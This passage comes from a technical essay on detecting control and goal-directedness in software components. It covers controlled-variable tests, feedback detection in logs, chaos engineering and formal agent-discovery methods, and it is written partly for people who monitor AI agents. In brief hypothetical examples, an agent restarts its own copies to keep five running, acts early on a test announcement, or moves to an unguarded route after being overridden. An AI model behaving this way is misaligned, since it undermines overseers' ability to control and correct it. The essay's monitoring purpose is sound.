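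### The steps of the test

Suppose jobs wait in a queue until a worker process is free, and a manager program decides how many workers to run. The test starts with a guess, here that the manager controls the length of the queue. The analyst then disturbs the queue by adding small surges of harmless jobs at irregular times.

The next step is to predict how far the queue would move if nothing opposed the surges. One way is to send the same surges to a copy of the system with a fixed number of workers. Suppose that the queue length in the copy has a standard deviation of 40 jobs, but only 5 in the live system. The ratio of expected to observed variance is then

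40² / 5² = 1600 / 25 = 64.

Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, calls the ratio of expected to observed variation *stability*. A value of 1 means no control. The analyst can calculate stability without knowing the reference value. In Marken's demonstration, a person uses a mouse to keep one line under another on a screen. Someone who deliberately keeps the line an inch to the right will have a large average error but still have high stability. In the same way, the analyst can't tell from the ratio of 64 whether the manager is aiming for 50 waiting jobs or 200.

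The analyst then looks for what cancelled the surges. If the number of workers rose and fell with the surges, the manager is the obvious candidate, and pausing it should return the standard deviation to about 40. Finally, the analyst checks that the manager must sense the queue to control it, which an engineer can test by replacing the manager's reading of the queue with a constant. If the queue then swings as widely as it did in the copy, the manager passes this check.

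Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, explains the test using the example of a beaver that may be building its dam to silence the noise of flowing water. An experimenter could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker near the dam. If the beaver quiets the loudspeaker by piling material around it, noise may be the controlled variable. Marken would accept this only tentatively, and only after trying other disturbances. If a disturbance has its full effect on the noise, the beaver isn't controlling noise, though it may be controlling something else.

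A second controller can go unnoticed because the first one is already correcting the errors. Suppose the operations agent also has an instruction to keep the queue short. As long as the manager keeps it short, the agent has no error to correct and may do nothing. To find out whether the agent would step in, the analyst would have to pause the manager or send surges too large for the manager's maximum number of workers to handle.

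### Four cursors and one handle

In Powers's experiments, practised subjects used a handle to move a cursor up and down a screen while a computer added a smoothly varying random disturbance to the handle's effect. Powers had used regular waves, but switched after a critic suggested that subjects were memorising them. When subjects tried to hold the cursor level with a row of dots, its typical deviation was only about 2 per cent of full scale.

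In another experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects chose one cursor and held it steady. On Powers's scale, zero means no control and negative numbers mean the subject's actions stabilised the cursor. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs, so a short test can suggest weak control where there is none. Control failed when Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

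Powers then asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant. Most eventually found one, such as the difference in height between two cursors or the alignment of three. While a subject kept two cursors level, both cursors moved up and down, so a test of either one alone would have shown no control. An agent in a cluster might similarly hold the cost per request steady while total cost and traffic both vary widely.

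This makes the initial guess the hardest part of the test, especially when two candidates usually move together. Suppose 10 jobs arrive every second and 100 are waiting, so each new job waits 10 seconds. The manager could be controlling either the queue length or the waiting time. If the analyst doubles the arrivals to 20 a second, a manager that controls queue length will bring the queue back to 100 jobs, which cuts the wait to 5 seconds, while one that controls waiting time will let the queue settle at 200 jobs, which keeps the wait at 10 seconds.

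The size of a component's response is a limited guide to how the component works. Powers programmed the computer to change how strongly the handle moved the cursor in different parts of its range. Subjects adjusted their movements to match, and most noticed nothing. The relationship between disturbance and response depended on the link from handle to cursor rather than on the subject. Suppose a surge brings 50 extra jobs a minute. If each worker can finish 10 a minute, the manager must add five workers to stop the queue growing, whatever formula it uses. If workers are half as fast, it must add ten, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the manager had become more sensitive.

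### How much of a disturbance remains

In Kennaway's equations, the controlled variable P is the sum of the controller's output O and the disturbance D. The simplest feedback rule makes the output proportional to the error:

O = K(R − P),

where R is the reference value and K is the *gain*. With R at zero, P = D − KP, which gives

P = D / (1 + K).

A gain of 9 therefore leaves 10 per cent of a constant disturbance's effect. Engineers call this remainder the *steady-state error*. A proportional controller can't remove it, because zero error would mean zero output, and nothing would oppose the disturbance. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised subjects, which leaves about 3 per cent. The manager in the example leaves one eighth of the queue's movement, as a proportional controller with a gain of 7 would if the surges were slow.

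An integrating controller, such as Kennaway's, can settle only when the error is zero, so a constant disturbance has no lasting effect. But if the disturbance grows at a steady rate, the output must keep growing too, which requires a constant error equal to the growth rate divided by the gain k.

Speed matters as much as strength. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, an integrating controller leaves the fraction

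ω / √(ω² + k²),

where ω is 2π divided by the length of one cycle. Take a controller that removes 63 per cent of a sudden error within a minute, which means that k is 1 per minute. It leaves about 10 per cent of a wave that takes an hour, but about 99 per cent of one that takes a minute. An analyst who tested it only with one-minute waves would find almost no control.

Overcorrection also limits components that act at intervals. Suppose a controller with a gain of 9 checks the variable once a minute and immediately applies its full correction. A constant disturbance of 1 would then produce readings of 1, −8 and 73, and the swings would grow until something broke. Powers shows that the controller can avoid this by moving only part of the way toward each new output. Moving a tenth of the way brings the error to its final value of 0.1 in one step, but moving a fifth of the way makes the error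 oscillate forever.

A stability ratio below 1 means the component made the disturbance worse. The component may be a controller that overcorrects, making the variable swing to both sides of its reference value. The cause may also be *positive feedback*, in which the response adds to the disturbance, as retries add to an overload. In Powers's equations, positive feedback with a loop gain of 0.5 doubles the effect of a disturbance, and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

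### A ball in a bowl

Some things resist a push without sensing it. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the centre, and the nail in Kennaway's example holds its board in place. Marken (2001) writes in *More Mind Readings* that control occurs when an actor's responses and the environment's effects vary in precisely equal and opposite ways. That condition alone would not exclude the nail, because the force it exerts on the board rises and falls exactly with the push.

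In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken recalls a better-known contrast from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move toward a magnet as directly as Romeo toward Juliet, but a card in between stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way past a wall. Marken uses this to argue that Rosenblueth and colleagues were wrong to count any movement toward a goal as purposeful. The ball is a harder case than the filings because it cancels part of the disturbance.

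The size of the remaining error isn't enough to tell a ball in a bowl from a controller. Suppose a steady breeze holds a ball 10 centimetres from the centre of a shallow bowl. In a bowl ten times as steep, the same breeze would move it only 1 centimetre. An engineer could get the same result by keeping the shallow bowl and adding a motor that measures the ball's position and pushes it back nine times as hard as the bowl does. The same equation describes the motor's push and the effect of the extra steepness. Nailing the ball in place would reduce the error even further without any sensing. A small error therefore isn't evidence of sensing, and a large one may mean either a shallow bowl or a weak controller.

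| What resists the push | Share of the effect that remains | Uses its own energy supply to resist? | Fails if sensing is blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep bowl | 10% | No | No |
| Shallow bowl with motor, gain 9 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Nail | Almost none | No | No |
| Integrating controller | None, if the push is constant | Yes | Yes |

Energy use distinguishes the ball from the motor. The ball returns with energy the push supplied by lifting it up the side. The motor draws energy from a battery or a socket, and it draws more when the push is stronger.

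Computing systems can resist disturbances without a controller. Suppose 50 clients each wait for an answer before sending another request. If the servers slow down, the clients send requests less often, and the queue can never exceed 50, even though no component measures it. Servers that are idle most of the time can also absorb a surge before a queue forms. An analyst who ignored this spare capacity and used only the number of extra jobs to predict how much the queue would grow without control would wrongly conclude that some component was controlling it.

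Energy use is a less reliable sign of control in a cluster than on a workbench, because idle servers use more electricity when a surge makes them busy, whether or not anything is controlling the queue. Checking whether a component committed extra resources, such as new workers, is more useful, and blocking its sensing is better still. Replacing the manager's reading of the queue with a constant doesn't change the 50 clients or the spare capacity, but it should end the manager's control.

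An agent with many tools may pass the other steps and still seem to fail this one. If an engineer freezes the dashboard that shows queue length, a language model might count the waiting jobs directly or infer the delay from users' complaints. The queue would then stay steady, just as it would if the resistance were passive. The analyst would need to check what else the agent read during the test and block those sources too.

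### Disturbances that the component doesn't measure

The surges of extra jobs do not show whether the manager checks its results. A feedforward manager might count arriving jobs and start one worker for every ten jobs per minute. It would hold the queue steady during surges without reading the queue's length.

The analyst can tell feedback from feedforward by slowing the disk, which lengthens the queue without changing the number of arrivals, as the hardware fault did when it slowed the autoscaler's servers. Subjects in Powers's cursor experiments could also detect the disturbance only by its effect, in their case on the cursors. The correlation between their handle movements and the disturbance was normally stronger than 0.99.

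Some components use both methods. If surges of arrivals leave a standard deviation of 5 jobs, and disk slowdowns that should have been just as disruptive leave 15, feedforward is probably helping to counter the surges. The comparison is harder with a language-model agent, which may have access to disk speeds, release notes and the engineers' calendar. An agent that reads an announcement of the test could add workers before the first surge arrives.

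### Scoring a controller from routine records

Engineers often can't disturb a live system, including a chemical process in a factory. Harris and Seppala's *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* reviews a way to judge a controller from its ordinary records. The method compares the variance of the controlled variable with the smallest variance any feedback controller could have achieved.

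The smallest achievable variance depends on delay. If new servers take two minutes to affect the load, a surge will disturb the load for those two minutes whatever the controller does. An engineer fits a statistical model that describes each deviation from the target as the sum of a new random shock and the fading effects of earlier ones. With ψ₁ as the share of a shock that remains after one reading, ψ₂ the share after two, and so on, the *Harris index* is

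(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_b₋₁) / (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …),

where b is the delay, counted in readings. The top line is the part of the variance that feedback comes too late to affect. Because no feedback controller can change that part, the engineer can estimate it while the existing controller is running. A score of 1 is the best possible. (Harris and Seppala also use one minus this ratio, so that zero is best.)

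Suppose 90 per cent of any deviation in load remains a minute later, 81 per cent after two minutes, and so on. With one reading a minute and a delay of two minutes, the index is 1.81/5.26, or 0.34. Better control could therefore remove about two thirds of the variance.

The index rates how well a controller performs when engineers already know it exists. It can't show whether a controller exists, because the load would also score 0.34 if it behaved this way with nothing controlling it. A variable that jumped to an unrelated value every minute would score a perfect 1 without any control, because there would be no lasting deviation for a controller to correct.

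Systems known to be controllers can also receive misleading scores. Harris and Seppala note that the best achievable variance may require violent adjustments, and that the ordinary calculation fails when a controller reaches a hard limit, such as a maximum number of servers. The Kubernetes autoscaler waits before it removes replicas, so it could score badly for a wait that its engineers intended. One modified index lets engineers choose a gentler standard, and another uses a longer prediction horizon so that they don't need to know the delay precisely.

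### Finding feedback in the order of events

Routine records may also show whether a component's actions respond to earlier results. Two slowly drifting series can seem related by accident, so the analyst first removes from each whatever its own past predicts, leaving only the surprises. If surprises in the number of workers come before surprises in the queue, the correlation is at a *positive lag* and suggests that workers affect the queue. If the queue's surprises come first, the correlation is at a *negative lag* and suggests feedback from the queue to the number of workers.

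A change in one series followed by a change in the other only suggests that the component is responding, because something else may drive both series at different speeds. For example, a software release might lengthen the queue at once, while the release script starts extra workers five minutes later. The queue would rise first in the logs even though the script never checked its length. Conversely, a real response may be missed if it happens within a single logging interval, because the correlation may then appear at lag zero, which doesn't show which series changed first.

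Nakano and Tagami (1989), in *A Test for the Presence of Pure Feedback*, trace formal methods to the 1970s. In 1974, Box and MacGregor proposed a simple procedure for detecting a feedback loop, and in 1975, Caines and Chan published a test for the absence of one. Nakano and Tagami test whether feedback alone could explain all the variation in the actions.

They applied it to 160 readings from a paper machine whose operator watched the weight of the paper and adjusted a gate. The test statistic was 38.94, below the threshold of about 43.8 for rejecting pure feedback, so the record was consistent with an operator who responded only to the paper. The deviations in weight had no apparent pattern from one reading to the next, which could result from excellent control or from a process that needed no control.

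Pure feedback also makes it impossible to tell from the record whether the actions did any good. Let q be the queue's deviation from its usual length and w the number of extra workers, and suppose that

qₜ₊₁ = a qₜ − b wₜ + noise

wₜ = c qₜ.

Here a is the share of a deviation that would remain without extra workers, b is the reduction that each extra worker brings, and c is the strength of the manager's response. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

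qₜ₊₁ = (a − bc) qₜ + noise.

Suppose the record shows that 20 per cent of a deviation remains at the next reading. Perhaps 90 per cent would have remained without the manager, and the extra workers removed the other 70 percentage points. But the deviation may equally have faded to 20 per cent by itself, while the manager's workers served another queue and had no effect on it. The two cases produce identical records, however long the analyst collects them.

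As with the randomised scheduler, the remedy is some variation in the actions that doesn't come from the queue, which control engineers call *dither*. This requires either interfering with the system, even slightly, or finding a log in which the actions already vary for unrelated reasons.

### Outages and planned faults

An outage is an unplanned disturbance, and it may push a variable much further than an analyst would dare to in a deliberate test. Old incident records are therefore a good place to look for components that counteracted a disturbance. The records are hard to interpret, though, because several things usually fail at once, engineers make repairs by hand, and nobody knows how the variable would have moved if nothing had opposed the fault.

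*Chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately causing faults to see whether a system withstands them, offers cleaner disturbances. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2017) describes how Netflix engineers start from a measure of the system's normal behaviour, such as the number of videos users start each second, and predict how a fault will affect it. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives one such prediction, that the number of videos served won't change if a program called ChaosMonkey shuts down one running copy of a service.

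These experiments resemble the test for the controlled variable, but Netflix's engineers use them to learn whether users will notice the fault. If users don't notice, a controller may have started a replacement, or the remaining copies may have had enough spare capacity. To find out which, engineers could repeat the experiment with the suspected controller paused and compare how far the measure moved. If it moved no further with the controller paused, the controller wasn't needed to keep it steady.

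Such a comparison is riskier than the original experiment because it removes a protection while the fault is active. *Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (2024) describes two safeguards that would suit it. Engineers limit the *blast radius*, the part of the system that a fault can reach, and prepare a way to return the system to its normal state. Small faults also make better tests, because a large one may push a controller to its limit and make it look weaker than it is.

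Software can now plan much of this testing. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) presents ChaosEater, in which language models define a Kubernetes system's normal states, choose faults to inject and write scripts that check whether each state stays within a threshold. Passing such a check is weak evidence of control. If the threshold for response time is 200 milliseconds and a fault raises it from 120 to 190, the script will pass even if nothing opposed the fault. An analyst would need the measurements and a prediction of how much the response time would have changed if nothing had opposed the fault.

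### An ordinary autoscaler can pass

An autoscaler with room to add servers can pass every step of the test. It offsets both a surge in traffic and a hardware fault that it doesn't measure, and it stops offsetting either when an engineer freezes its load reading. A household thermostat can pass too. The test shows that a component controls a particular variable against disturbances of the size and speed that the analyst tried. It doesn't show what the component would do if its usual action stopped working. An engineer can learn that only by changing what the action does.

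For people who monitor AI agents, which variable an agent controls may matter more than the fact that it passed the test. Suppose an operations agent holds response time below 200 milliseconds, as instructed. If it also held the number of its own running copies at five, starting a new one whenever an engineer removed one, the test would have detected control that nobody asked for. The mechanism might still be a simple restart rule left in a configuration file, so the engineers would need to check the configuration before drawing conclusions about the agent.

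## Does the component adapt when its actions change their effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks a pipe has a useful effect, but it isn't adapted to that effect, because nothing about the rock depends on what it does to the water.

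### A mouse on ice

In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can set off left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. If the mouse sets off right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

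pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it sets off left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that p is 0.25. Setting off right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and the mouse does better to set off left and slip. A mouse that still heads right is following a habit, however well the habit used to work.

A change can show whether the mouse adapts only if it alters which action is best. If p rose to 0.95, setting off to the right would still be the better choice, so a mouse that adapts would behave just like one that doesn't.

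Kenton and colleagues call p and q *mechanism variables*. A mechanism variable sets how an ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position on one occasion, depends on its causes on every occasion. Altering the ice permanently is a *mechanism change*, a lasting change in how actions produce results, whereas lifting the mouse into the left-hand square changes its position only on that occasion. The mouse's decision rule is also a mechanism variable, and the experiment tests whether it depends on the others. The mouse needs time to discover the new conditions, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many runs and measures the rule once learning has settled.

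### From experiments to a graph

In Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, the experimenter takes two variables at a time, holds the rest fixed, varies one of the two, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. For the mouse, this gives the expected arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese. It also gives arrows from p and q to the decision rule, because the rule depends on what will happen after the choice.

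These arrows don't yet show what the mouse is trying to get. To find out whether it values the right-hand square for its own sake, the experimenter can deliver cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds to the cheese's location because its choice can affect whether it gets the cheese. If the response disappears when the choice no longer moves the mouse, the algorithm marks the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its objective.

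Kenton and colleagues prove that the finished graph is correct under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best action under every change and learn of each change in time to respond. The experimenter must be able to set every mechanism at will. No two agents may share an objective, because the algorithm would merge them into one. For example, it would merge an autoscaler and an operations agent that both worked to keep response time low.

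The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. To rule out a single arrow between two of 20 two-valued variables, an experimenter following the basic procedure would have to try all 2¹⁸, or 262,144, settings of the other 18. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient procedures, but on a serving cluster an experimenter could realistically make only one or two well-chosen changes.

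### When more servers make things worse

Suppose the engineers have set the autoscaler to read response time instead of load, with a target of 200 milliseconds, and twelve replicas have been meeting that target. A migration then connects every replica to one shared database, which slows down as more of them connect. Each running replica now adds 20 milliseconds to the response time, so with twelve replicas it is 240 milliseconds.

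The Kubernetes formula computes 12 × 240/200 = 14.4 and rounds up to 15. Another component might start the same way but then compare response times before and after its own action.

| Check | Replicas, fixed formula | Response time | Replicas, results tracked | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 240 ms | 12 | 240 ms |
| 2 | 15 | 300 ms | 15 | 300 ms |
| 3 | 23 | 460 ms | 12 | 240 ms |
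| 4 | 40 (maximum) | 800 ms | 10 | 200 ms |

The formula adds more replicas after each failure. An analyst can't tell the two components apart until the third check, so they can't learn much from the first action after a change.

This test requires the reversal. If the migration had only halved each replica's speed, the fixed formula would still have met its target by doubling the number of replicas. Ordinary feedback can compensate for a weaker effect, as it did for Powers's subjects when the computer changed the strength of their handle's effect, but it can't compensate for a reversed one.

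Something similar can happen in real software. *Throttling Concurrency in the CLR 4.0 ThreadPool* (Fuentes, 2010) describes the component of Microsoft's .NET platform that decides how many threads, or streams of work, a program runs at once. An early approach was to add threads whenever the processor looked underused. But a computer short of memory keeps moving data to and from its disk, which leaves the processor idle. Extra threads take up more memory and make the processor idler still, so this approach would add even more threads.

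### Controllers that test their own effects

For decades, engineers have built *adaptive controllers*, which change their own rules when the effects of their actions change. A self-tuning regulator, for example, keeps re-estimating how strongly its actions affect the controlled variable and recalculates its rule from the latest estimate. *Extremum seeking* needs no model of those effects. *Extremum Seeking Control* (Oliveira, 2026) traces the method to a scheme that the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed for electric railways in 1922.

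An extremum-seeking controller adds a small, regular wave to its own setting and checks whether performance rises and falls with it. Suppose a program with θ threads completes

f(θ) = 1000 − (θ − 20)²

pieces of work a second. Twenty threads would be best, but the controller doesn't have this formula. With a setting of 12, it alternates between 11 and 13 threads and completes 919 and 951 pieces of work. More threads helped, so it raises the setting. With a setting of 26, it completes 975 with 25 threads and 951 with 27, so it lowers the setting. At 20, one thread more and one thread fewer do equally well, and the setting stays put.

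The standard version uses a smooth wave. If θ̂ is the current setting, a the height of the wave, ω its speed and k the gain, then

θ = θ̂ + a sin(ωt)

dθ̂/dt = k a sin(ωt) f(θ).

The second equation multiplies performance by the wave. Over a full cycle, the product averages above zero if the two rise together and below zero if one rises as the other falls. For a fast wave, the average movement is

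dθ̂/dt = (k a² f″ / 2)(θ̂ − θ*),

where θ* is the best setting and f″ is the curvature of f, here −2. With a = 1 and k = 0.1 per minute, the distance to the best setting shrinks by about 10 per cent a minute, so a gap of eight threads falls to about three in ten minutes.

If a slower database reduces the best number of threads from 20 to 8, the controller removes threads at a setting of 12, where it would previously have added them. It does so because 11 threads now complete 991 pieces of work and 13 complete 975, although it gets no direct information about the database. The controller's code is fixed, but it uses the results of the controller's own recent changes, so the choice at 12 threads reverses when those results reverse. The autoscaler's formula gives the same output for 240 milliseconds whatever happened last time.

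The controller therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test, but it doesn't change the objective its designer gave it. Oliveira notes that the user has to know whether the curve has a maximum or a minimum and choose the sign of k accordingly. With the wrong sign, the controller would move steadily away from the best setting.

The .NET thread pool later adopted much the same method. Its engineers first tried adding threads and keeping them if the pool completed more work. This was unreliable because, as Fuentes shows, the amount of work completed fluctuated widely even when the number of threads was constant. They then had the pool vary the number of active threads in a known wave pattern and look for the same pattern in the amount of work completed. The drawbacks are that the number of threads is always at least one away from the best, and the pool adapts slowly when individual pieces of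 work take a long time.

*Applying Control Theory in the Real World* (Hellerstein, Morrison and Eilebrecht, 2009) puts the number of Windows computers with the .NET thread pool at about a billion. Adaptation to changed effects is therefore common, and a monitor that treated it as a sign of an AI agent would flag ordinary software. The pool's algorithm assumes that every piece of work is useful, so during a retry storm it could adapt successfully and finish more requests that clients have stopped waiting for.

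Some controllers can even find out which way to push. Morse had conjectured that no smooth controller could do this for every linear system with one input and one output, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts, but Nussbaum proved the conjecture false in 1983. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give the simplest case. The error x changes according to dx/dt = ax + bu, and the controller has no information about whether b is positive or negative. It applies

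u = N(k)x, with dk/dt = x²,

where N swings between larger and larger positive and negative values as k grows. One suitable choice is N(k) = k² cos k. While an error remains, k keeps growing, and sooner or later N reverses the push. Once a push works, the error dies away, k stops growing and N stays where it is.

The error can grow while the controller adapts. If a = 0, b = −1, k starts at zero and the error starts at 1, the equations give an error that shrinks to about 0.26, grows to 6.4, and then disappears. If the log ended while the error was growing, an analyst would conclude that the controller was making things worse, which would be true for that period.

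### Where the component ends

The thermostat with the altered heater fails the test, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the alteration. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. They treat most policies trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

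In a log, choosing this boundary also means choosing a time span. The router that engineers retrain every week doesn't adapt within an afternoon, but it does adapt over two months if the engineers count as part of the system.

Language models are harder to classify. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and grades systems by how they adapt. A thermostat doesn't adapt. A language model adapts through its context, the text it is working from, while its weights stay the same. Some robotic grippers update their own parameters, and people can abandon a strategy.

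Suppose the operations agent adds replicas after the migration, sees that response time has risen, and removes them again. It has adapted within one session, without any change to its weights. If each session ended after a single action and left no notes for the next, the same model might add replicas at every alarm, and its log would look like the autoscaler's. A memory file could let it adapt across sessions. The test therefore applies to the model together with its memory, its tools and the time it has to see results.

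A component may also fail to adapt because it has no information about the change. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that avoids this problem by assuming the agent is told about each change. If the agent then chooses almost as well as possible across a wide family of changes, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment that matter to its objective. The thread pool falls far short of this standard because it copes with only one kind of change, a shift in the best number of threads. It would make sense for analysts to record which changes a component has coped with instead of a single pass or fail. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a cluster, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the relevant conditions, whereas a scheduler's choices change the length of the queue it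 faces next.

### Changing the goal instead of the effects

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes a different property, which Flint calls *retargetability* and Kenton and colleagues call redirectability. A system that keeps moving toward a small set of states despite disturbances is retargetable if a tiny change inside it would send it just as reliably toward a different set. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another place, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different spot in a valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would take a change to the genetic code in all its cells.

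A component can be retargetable without being able to adapt. Anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, or an autoscaler by editing one number, but neither adapts when its actions start to have the opposite effect. *General agents contain world models* (2025) draws a corresponding distinction between agents' ability to generalise to new goals and their ability to adapt to new environments, and suggests that these require different degrees of causal knowledge.

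Kenton and colleagues object that retargetability doesn't show which part of a system is the agent, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Lowering the limit on database connections, for instance, might make a whole cluster settle at a new response time, although the limit isn't pursuing a goal. Engineers who already suspect a component can still use retargetability to judge whether they can correct its goal, and adaptation to judge whether blocking one method is likely to be enough.

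### Migrations, prices and interfaces

Kenton and colleagues assume that someone can run experiments, and they leave discovering agents from observation alone to future work. But mechanisms in running systems change for ordinary business reasons, and the logs may record what each component did next. Using these records as tests is a natural but unproven extension of the method.

Interface changes can provide especially clear cases. Suppose a command that used to set the total number of servers now adds that number to the existing total. If 12 servers are running and a script passes 12 to the command, the total rises to 24. At the next alarm, the script passes 12 again and the total rises to 36. A component that tracks results would start passing small numbers or stop using the command.

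A price change can show whether a component is also trying to hold down costs. If a cloud provider doubles the price of its fastest servers, the servers still have the same effect on response time. A component that pursues only fast responses has no reason to switch, while one that also holds down costs does. But if the price is among the component's regular inputs, a component following a fixed rule such as "rent the cheapest server that is fast enough" will switch too. The best evidence of goal-directed control therefore comes from changes that the component's existing rule had no input for.

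Overseers also change the effects of an agent's actions when they withdraw a permission or start to override the agent. Kenton and colleagues find that when a person can override an agent's decisions, the agent's best decision rule generally depends on how the overrides work. An agent that changes its method after an override may therefore just be competent. The new method matters more to the overseer than the change itself, because the agent could switch to requesting approval or to using an unguarded route to the same result.

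In each of these cases, an analyst would check whether the component takes its usual action in a familiar situation, the action has a new effect, and the component then acts differently when the situation returns. If the component changes its action before it has encountered the new effect, it may have read an announcement, or someone may have changed its rule.

### Other reasons for a new method

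The most obvious rival explanation is that an operator edited the configuration. Suppose the autoscaler adds replicas for an hour after the migration and then starts removing them. If an engineer rewrote its rule at that moment and the log omits configuration changes, the autoscaler will appear to have learned from its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can make the same error. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. The algorithm marks the blueprint as the decision when the graph includes all the variables, but marks the thermometer instead if the modeller leaves the blueprint out.

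A component can also appear to have learned when it has only reached a limit. The autoscaler in the thought experiment stopped adding replicas at 40 because that was its maximum, so a reversal is better evidence of adaptation than a halt. Even a reversal may come from an old rule that no earlier event had triggered, such as "remove replicas when the database has more than 500 connections". A fall in traffic would also reduce the number of replicas. A language-model agent's behavior may have changed because the provider replaced the underlying model in the same week.

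Companies often migrate their clusters on different days, so the analyst can compare them. If the component in each cluster changes its method shortly after that cluster migrates, while components elsewhere carry on as before, a company-wide change of settings or model is unlikely to be the cause. The migration itself may have brought new settings, so the analyst also has to read its list of changes.

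## Can observed behaviour show that a component has a goal?

An analyst who can't interfere with a running system can still ask what goal would explain the choices in its log. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) illustrates this reasoning with a chess-playing computer, whose next move can be predicted in three ways. From the *physical stance*, an engineer would trace energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but would take an absurd amount of effort. From the *design stance*, a programmer would follow the program's instructions. From the *intentional stance*, an opponent would expect the best move for a player who wants to win and has the computer's information.

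In Dennett's account, something is an intentional system only in relation to a person's strategy for predicting it. He didn't claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. An engineer might likewise expect an autoscaler to "keep load near 60 per cent" when planning for a busy day, then read its formula when something goes wrong.

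Predictions of this kind require assumptions about both the agent's goal and its information. If an operations agent adds servers and this slows responses, it may be aiming for slow responses, or it may be aiming for fast ones but have outdated information about the database. A record of what the agent had read would help to distinguish these explanations. Dennett accepted that beliefs and desires can only be ascribed together. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) builds this into its mathematics by giving a system a single kind of state with both belief-like and desire-like features.

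### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* takes the actions that best serve some function, apart from occasional mistakes. For a recorded series of choices, let M_d be the probability that device rules give to those choices, averaged over many possible rules, and let M_g be the corresponding average over many possible goals. If the two kinds of description start with equal odds, then

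P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle they moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The agents' possible goals were the four balloons. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigned to the path, so a lower score means a better fit.

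| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing balloons midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

On the straight path, the gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to reach, and an imperfect attempt to reach it still explained the path better than simple reactions did.

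The path that switched from one balloon to another looked like an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change. With one fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14 and would have fit the path worse than the device description. An analyst who assumed that an operations agent had one goal all day could similarly mistake the agent for a device when it moved from one incident to another.

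The calculation gave the random path a 92 per cent probability of being a device. A fair four-way choice at each of its 100 steps would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description scored. The calculation has no option for "neither", so the 92 per cent means only that the device description fitted slightly less badly than the other.

### A hundred routing choices

Suppose a router chose between two servers 100 times and always picked the quicker one. Suppose also that a hash rule gives each of these choices a probability of 0.99, with 1 per cent left for logging errors, and that the hypothesis "it reduces response time" gives each a probability of 0.9, with 10 per cent left for mistakes. The ratio is

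(0.99 / 0.9)¹⁰⁰ = 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800.

The evidence therefore favours the hash rule by about 13,800 to 1, before the analyst considers how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. One prior that Orseau and colleagues discuss halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the hash rule took 14 more bits to write down than the goal, this prior would cancel the rule's advantage.

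The rule's lead also comes entirely from the assumed error rates, because all 100 choices agree with both hypotheses. One version of Orseau and colleagues' method averages over every possible error rate instead of fixing one. Under the goal hypothesis, the whole record would then have a probability of 1 in 101 instead of about 1 in 38,000, and the rule would lead by only 37 to 1. Averaging over the rule's error rate as well would produce a tie.

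A few choices for which the hypotheses make different predictions would be stronger evidence than another hundred like these. If the hash points to the slow server, the router sends the request there with probability 0.99 under the rule and 0.1 under the goal. Three requests sent there would multiply the odds in favour of the rule by about 970.

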